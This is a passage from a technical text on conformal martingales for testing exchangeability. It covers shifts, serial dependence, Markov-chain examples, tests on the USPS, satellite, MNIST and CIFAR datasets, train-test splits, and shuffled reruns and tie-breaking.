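A martingale has limited time to detect a temporary shift. If ten patients with the new strain arrive after 1,000 ordinary ones, the ideal bet gains almost 5 nats, enough to raise the evidence from 1 to above 100 in an average run. If the bettor keeps making the same bet after the outbreak ends, it loses 0.5 nats per patient, and ten ordinary patients cancel the gain. A clinic that reads the evidence once a week could therefore miss the alarm, but it can safely act on the highest value since the last reading.

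If a shift lasts long enough for a growing reference set to absorb it, the return to normal is another detectable change. After 200 ordinary patients and 200 with the new strain, the reference set is an equal mixture of the two. If the next patients are ordinary, their temperatures look unusually low, and a suitable bet gains 0.11 nats from each at first. With a fixed reference set of ordinary patients, these patients look normal immediately.

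Recurring shifts never settle into one new distribution. Suppose temperatures follow N(1,1) every winter and N(0,1) every summer, with equally many patients in each season. After several years, a growing reference set contains the two seasons in nearly equal parts. Small p-values are common in winter and large ones in summer, but over a whole year the p-values are close to uniform, so no constant bet gains in the long run. A bettor who changes direction with the seasons can keep gaining 0.11 nats per patient. The Simple Jumper can do this to some extent, because it moves 1% of its capital among upward, downward and neutral bets at every step. The delay theorems of Liu and colleagues assume one lasting new distribution, so they don't cover recurring shifts.

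A fixed reference set from the summer would make the evidence rise every winter. If the clinic expects this and wants to detect only other changes, it can rank winter patients against earlier winter patients, using seasons as the categories of a Mondrian conformal martingale. The clinic then needs at least one full winter of data before it can recognise an unusual winter.

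## Non-random order in datasets that appear stationary

A dataset can have the same composition throughout and still fail exchangeability, because exchangeability concerns the order of the observations as well as their frequencies. Suppose a clinic's file contains 500 patients with flu and 500 without. If someone has sorted it by diagnosis, it changes abruptly in the middle, which the totals don't show. If the records arrived in batches of ten from two hospitals, every stretch of a few hundred records looks much like any other, but neighbouring records resemble each other more than distant ones do. The file may also combine training and test data that different people collected. Or the patients may infect one another in the waiting room, so that each diagnosis depends on the one before.

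A sequence is stationary if the joint distribution of a stretch does not depend on where the stretch starts. IID sequences are stationary, but so are many sequences with serial dependence, in which an observation depends on earlier ones. Every observation in a stationary sequence has the same distribution, so none of the shifts described so far has occurred. The proof that a conformal martingale cannot detect a shift that leaves the score distribution unchanged assumes independent observations, so it does not apply to sequences with serial dependence. A conformal martingale can detect serial dependence if the scores preserve it and the bets exploit it.

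### An alternating sequence

Suppose someone merges a list of negative test results with a list of positive ones by taking one from each in turn, so that the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The score is the label itself. If $k$ of the first $n$ labels are ones, a new 1 has a p-value between 0 and $k/n$, and a new 0 has one between $k/n$ and 1. At even positions the label is 1 and exactly half the labels so far are ones, so the p-value is uniform on $[0, 0.5]$. At odd positions it is uniform on

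$$\left[\frac{n-1}{2n},\, 1\right],$$

which is almost $[0.5, 1]$ once $n$ is large.

The p-values therefore alternate between the two halves of the interval, but their histogram is nearly flat. A bettor who uses the same betting function $f$ at every step has a long-run growth rate of $\int_0^1 \log f(u)\,du$, which is never positive. A bettor who looks at the last p-value and stakes everything on the opposite half doubles the evidence with each success, a gain of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so seven successes in a row raise it from 1 to 128.

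Staking everything is risky because the boundary at odd positions lies slightly below 0.5. The p-value of a 0 falls in the wrong half with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the bettor then loses everything. If the bets start at the 102nd observation, the bettor wins the first seven with probability 96%, but a bettor who never stops will eventually go bankrupt.

A bettor who knows the pattern can avoid this by betting on the exact intervals. The return is 2 at even positions and $2n/(n+1)$ at odd ones, so from the second observation onwards the evidence is 2, 3, 6, 10, 20, 35, 70 and 126. The final value equals the number of ways to arrange four ones and five zeros. Under exchangeability these arrangements are equally probable, so 126 is the fair return for predicting the right one.

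### Markov chains

Real data seldom alternate so strictly. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next observation depend only on the present one. *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2022) studies two such chains of zeros and ones. In the easy case, the next observation equals the present one with probability 0.9, so runs of equal values average ten observations. In the hard case, this probability is 0.6. In both cases, 0 and 1 have equal overall probability at every position.

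In the easy case, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0405$, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has probability $0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0005$. If the data were exchangeable, these probabilities would be equal, because both sequences contain two zeros and two ones.

A bettor who sees the data and knows the chain can use the likelihood ratio against independent fair coin tosses. If the next value equals the present one with probability $a$, the growth rate is

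$$a \ln(2a) + (1-a)\ln\big(2(1-a)\big).$$

This is 0.368 nats per observation in the easy case and 0.020 in the hard case, so reaching evidence of 100 takes about 13 and 229 observations, respectively.

This likelihood ratio, which Vovk and colleagues call the upper benchmark, is a martingale only if ones have a frequency of exactly 0.5, which a valid test of exchangeability can't assume. Their lower benchmark compares the chain with the constant frequency that best fits the observed data. In long sequences, the difference between the two benchmarks averages about 0.75 nats in the hard case and 4.5 nats in the easy case. Both differences are small compared with the total evidence from 10,000 observations, which averages about 201 and 3,681 nats respectively.

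A conformal bettor sees only p-values, computed here with the label as the score. A p-value far below the current share of ones must come from a 1, but a p-value close to that share could come from either label. The Bayes–Kelly martingale therefore tracks the probability of each combination of the latest label and the number of ones so far, updates these probabilities with every p-value, and bets according to the resulting prediction.

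In simulations with 10,000 observations, this martingale almost coincided with both benchmarks. In the easy case, all three ended at about $10^{1660}$. Ramdas and colleagues designed a process to work against every Markov chain without knowing the probabilities, and it ended at about $10^{90}$ in the hard case. The Simple Jumper did poorly in both cases at all three settings tried. Its bets drift gradually in one direction or the other, which does not suit data that keep switching.

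Vovk and colleagues also tried a much simpler bet, which treats a p-value of at most 0.5 as a 1 and any other as a 0. In the easy case, it multiplies the evidence by 1.8 when two successive p-values fall in the same half and by 0.2 otherwise. It usually did worse than the full method, particularly in the easy case. Long runs make the share of ones stray further from one half, so the bettor misreads more labels. Each misreading in the middle of a run also turns two winning bets into losing ones, which leaves the evidence 81 times smaller than it would otherwise be in the easy case, but only 2.25 times smaller in the hard one.

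These results are about as good as one could hope for, but the bettor knew the exact transition probabilities. When these are unknown, Vovk and colleagues suggest averaging martingales over a grid of possible values. The average is valid because all the martingales use the same p-values, and with a grid of 100 combinations it is at most 4.6 nats below the best one. Extending the result beyond zeros and ones is harder. Vovk and colleagues think the close match suggests that conformal testing is efficient in general, but *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* describes the theoretical results on efficiency as limited to toy binary situations. With images or other complex data, the score may discard the dependence before the betting starts.

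### How a score can expose dependence

With some scores, serial dependence produces an excess of small p-values, so even a simple bet can detect it. Suppose a file of continuous measurements contains every record twice, in adjacent rows, and the score is the distance to the nearest other record so far. At each odd row $n$, the new record has no copy yet, while every earlier record has one at distance zero. The new record therefore has the highest score, and its p-value is below $1/n$. At each even row, the copy arrives, all the distances are zero, and random tie-breaking makes the p-value uniform.

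Half of the p-values are therefore close to zero, although every row has the same distribution. With the power bet and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the expected log evidence passes 4.6 nats at the 17th row.

If the score is instead the distance to a separate training set, both copies get the same score and therefore nearly equal p-values, but a histogram of all the p-values shows nothing unusual. The clinic needs a bet that uses the previous p-value, as in the alternating sequence. Less extreme clusters, such as several digits by one writer or several samples from one batch, can have a similar effect. When a cluster starts, the score compares its first member with older records that already have close matches in the data.

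### Postal digits and satellite images

The best-known example of a dataset with an informative order is the US Postal Service collection of handwritten digits. The digits come from real postal codes, and each is a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. The usual file has 7,291 training images followed by 2,007 test images. In the 2003 paper that introduced conformal martingales, one martingale exceeded $10^{18}$ on this dataset.

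Fedorova and colleagues joined the two parts and ran the test in the recorded order. Their score was the ratio of nearest-neighbour distances described at the start, and they recalculated all the scores whenever an image arrived. The learned bet and the simple mixture of power bets both ended far above any usual alarm level, but after random shuffling both ended at about 0.01.

With the same score, Vovk used a more elaborate mixture in which the exponent of the power bet can change over time and the bettor can skip some rounds. Its final value was $4.71 \times 10^{18}$ in the recorded order and 0.0142 after shuffling. Vovk also applied an older test, Bartels's ratio test, to the complete list of scores. This test checks whether the ranks of successive scores differ less than they would in a random order. The p-value was $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ with ordinary distances between images and $7.5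 \times 10^{-16}$ with a distance designed to discount small distortions.

The boundary between training and test images cannot explain all of this evidence. Vovk writes that retraining a classifier would already be desirable after about the 2,400th image, with almost 5,000 training images still to come. Vovk also found departures in both parts of the split described earlier, which separates evidence about labels from evidence within labels.

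The Statlog Satellite dataset has 6,435 examples, 4,435 for training and 2,000 for testing. Each example covers a 3 × 3 square of pixels from a satellite image, with four spectral values per pixel, and the label gives the class of the central pixel. With the examples in their recorded order, Fedorova and colleagues obtained a final martingale value of 560 with the simple mixture and $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ with the learned bet. Shuffling the examples reduced both values to about 0.01.

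Here too, most of the evidence came from the training part. The learned bet had reached about 90% of its final log evidence after the first 1,000 examples. The simple mixture was still below 1 at that point and recovered only later, so a shorter file would have looked exchangeable to anyone using only that bet.

### Tests of other common datasets

Newer tests check for non-random order without a martingale. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (Li, Mueller and Yao, 2025) describes a test that compares the average similarity between examples that are close together in a file with the average over all pairs. The paper applies this test, two tests for change points and one for serial dependence to the first 800 training images of MNIST, another standard collection of handwritten digits.

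| Data | General test | Change-point test 1 | Change-point test 2 | Serial-dependence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.00 |
| One vector per image | 0.569 | 0.699 | 0.197 | 0.10 |

The entries are p-values for the whole sample, so small ones are evidence against the IID assumption. In the first row, the general test and the serial-dependence test reject this assumption at the 5% level used in the paper. The change-point tests don't, although they would at a 10% level. Li and colleagues consider it plausible that the images are autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring images in the file resemble one another.

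For the second row, they reduced each image to the first left singular vector of its pixel matrix, which has 28 numbers. No test rejected the IID assumption at the 5% level, and they treat these vectors as IID. But the vectors come from the same 800 images in the same order. The reduction may have discarded the dependence, or left too little for the tests to detect in 800 examples, much as a poor nonconformity score would.

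*Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) describes a test that finds the ten nearest neighbours of each example and counts how many places away each one is in the file. The test compares these gaps with the gaps between all pairs of examples, then repeats the calculation for 25 random orders to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

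The test was run on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after their order had been deliberately disturbed. One subset had 10,000 images sorted by class, another had 5,000 with slowly changing class frequencies, and a third had 2,500 with a block of 250 aeroplanes in the middle. The test did not use the class labels, but it gave low p-values in almost all of the 50 runs of each experiment. On randomly drawn images, its p-values looked uniform. These experiments show that the test can detect known disturbances, but they do not show that CIFAR-10's original order is informative.

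Cummings and colleagues also simulated points that depend on the three before them but are supposed to share one distribution. Their test detected the dependence reliably, and so did a standard autocorrelation test. However, the points don't quite share one distribution, because the first three have a variance of 1 in each direction and the fourth already has a variance of 2.22. Some of the evidence could therefore come from the spread of the early points, which isn't a problem for the Markov chains above.

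### What evidence of order means for prediction

High evidence in the recorded order means that the order carries information, but it doesn't identify the source, which could be a new scanner, a change of staff, sorting, copied records or dependence between neighbours. The point where the evidence starts to grow can help to find the source. On the records of absences from work discussed earlier, Vovk's martingales gave no evidence until at least the 650th of 740 absences, so an investigator would start with the last few months. For image data, Cummings and colleagues give each example its own score, and in their experiment these scores dipped visibly at the block of aeroplanes.

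Evidence against exchangeability does not show that a predictor is making more mistakes. A fixed classifier has the same error rate on a file whatever the order of the examples, so sorting the file by label can produce very strong evidence without changing the error rate. Dependence between examples can even make prediction easier. In the easy Markov chain, predicting that the next value will repeat the last one is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a prediction that ignores the order.

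The order of the postal digits does affect prediction, though less than one might expect from the evidence. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* used a nearest-neighbour method to produce a 95% prediction set for each digit from all the earlier ones. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Recorded order, first 7,291 | Recorded order, last 2,007 | Shuffled, first 7,291 | Shuffled, last 2,007 |
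|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets without the true label | 5.2% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Empty sets | 3.6% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Wrong labels among one-label sets | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

In the recorded order, the error rate rose from about 5%, the promised rate, to more than 8% in the test part. Nearly all of the increase came from empty sets, which occur when no label fits the image well. An empty set counts as an error, but the user can see that something is wrong and send the image to a person. When the method gave exactly one label, it was wrong about as rarely as before. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* remarks that whether 8% is acceptable when 5% was promised depends on the circumstances.

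The martingale had provided strong evidence against exchangeability long before the test part, but the prediction sets still had an average error rate close to 5%. This doesn't refute Vovk's advice to retrain, because the prediction method in the table learned from every new digit. A classifier that stopped learning after the first 2,400 digits might have done worse, but someone would have to measure its errors to find out.

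### What shuffling removes

Randomly shuffling any file makes it exchangeable. Given the records, each of their $N!$ orders is equally probable after the shuffle, and rearranging the result in any fixed way leaves them equally probable. For example, shuffling the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 produces each of its six distinct arrangements with probability 1/6. A conformal martingale run on the shuffled file therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, even if it would have reached $10^{18}$ on the file in its recorded order.

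This makes shuffling useful for training, but shuffling can also hide a change that matters after deployment. Suppose the clinic has records of 1,000 patients exposed to flu, and the health authority changed its case definition after the first 500. Under the old definition 90% of exposed patients had flu, and under the new one 60% do. A classifier that doesn't have the date as an input will predict flu for all of them. If the clinic tests it on a random sample held out from the shuffled records, it will measure an accuracy of about 75%. Future patients will all fall under the new definition, so the classifier's accuracy on them will be 60%.

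If the clinic instead holds out the latest 200 patients, it will measure about 60%. Cummings and colleagues recommend holding out the most recent data when a distribution drifts, because those data represent future conditions better than a random sample does. A martingale run on the patients in their recorded order can also reveal the change. If its value is 1 when the definition changes, it reaches 100 after about 15 exposed patients with the ideal bet.

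A random split is the right choice for some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares two analysts working with transaction records. One must predict future transactions and should test on later data. The other applies a model to transactions from the same historical pool as the training data, so a random split matches the task even though the transactions are not independent. A split by time would make the second analyst's model look worse than it is. No test of exchangeability can determine which split to use, because the choice depends on how the model will be used.

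*Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020) describes a project on sea-depth measurements in which an initial random split failed because successive measurements depended on one another and the data came from different sources. A random split can put close neighbours in both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures how well the model remembers its training data.

Copied records cause the same problem, and after shuffling no exchangeability test can find them. In a file of 500 distinct records, each appearing twice, the nearest-neighbour score detected the copies within about 17 rows when the file was in its original order, with copies in adjacent rows. After shuffling, the p-values are uniform. But if the clinic trains a model on a random half of the file and tests it on the other half, each test record has a 50% chance of having its copy in the training half, and a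 model that memorizes its training data will look far better than it is.

Hutter (2022), in *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables*, shows that other tests, which ignore the order of the data, can sometimes reject independence even in well-shuffled data. If every record occurs exactly twice, for example, independent draws are a very unlikely explanation. Hutter suggests using such tests on deep-learning data collected from the internet, where duplicates are common.

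### Shuffled reruns and repeated tie-breaking

Rerunning the whole procedure on a shuffled copy of the data is a good check on the software. The evidence should usually end below 1, as it did for the digits and satellite images. If it grows large, the likely cause is a mistake, such as a score that depends on an example's position. A less obvious mistake, which Vovk mentions, is to use efficient software that assumes the distance between two images is symmetric. Some implementations of the distance give a different result when the images are swapped, and the software then loses its guarantee. Vovk avoids this by averaging the two distances.

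Rerunning the martingale on many shuffled copies of the dataset also provides a test of exchangeability. If the data are exchangeable, the recorded order is itself a random order, so the chance that it yields more evidence than all of 99 shuffled copies is at most 1 in 100. This remains true if the analyst tries 20 scores and keeps the highest result, as long as the same is done for every shuffled copy. The test needs the complete dataset, so it can't replace an alarm that runs while the data arrive.

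Partial shuffling can narrow down the cause of non-exchangeability. For the postal digits, an analyst could shuffle the training images among themselves and the test images among themselves. Any evidence against exchangeability that reliably remains must come from a difference between the two parts. If the evidence disappears, the order within the parts was probably responsible, although a weak score or bet could also miss a difference between the parts.

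The evidence also depends on the random numbers that break ties, and repeating the test with new random numbers shows how much. For images the effect is usually small because exact ties are rare. Fedorova and colleagues got a final value of $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ for the simple mixture and Vovk got $2.18 \times 10^{10}$, a negligible difference on a log scale. When the data are all zeros and ones, ties are common, so almost every p-value depends heavily on its random number. In the alternating sequence, the seven all-or-nothing bets starting at the 102nd observation end at 128 in about 96% of repetitions on the same data and at zero in the rest.

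An analyst can safely average the final values from repeated tie-breaking if the number of repetitions and the final observation are both fixed in advance. Each final value then has an expected value of 1 under exchangeability, so their average does too, and the average reaches 100 with probability at most 1%. For the seven bets on the alternating sequence, the average over many repetitions would be about 123. The 1% bound does not hold if the analyst repeats the tie-breaking until the result looks good and then reports only the highest value.
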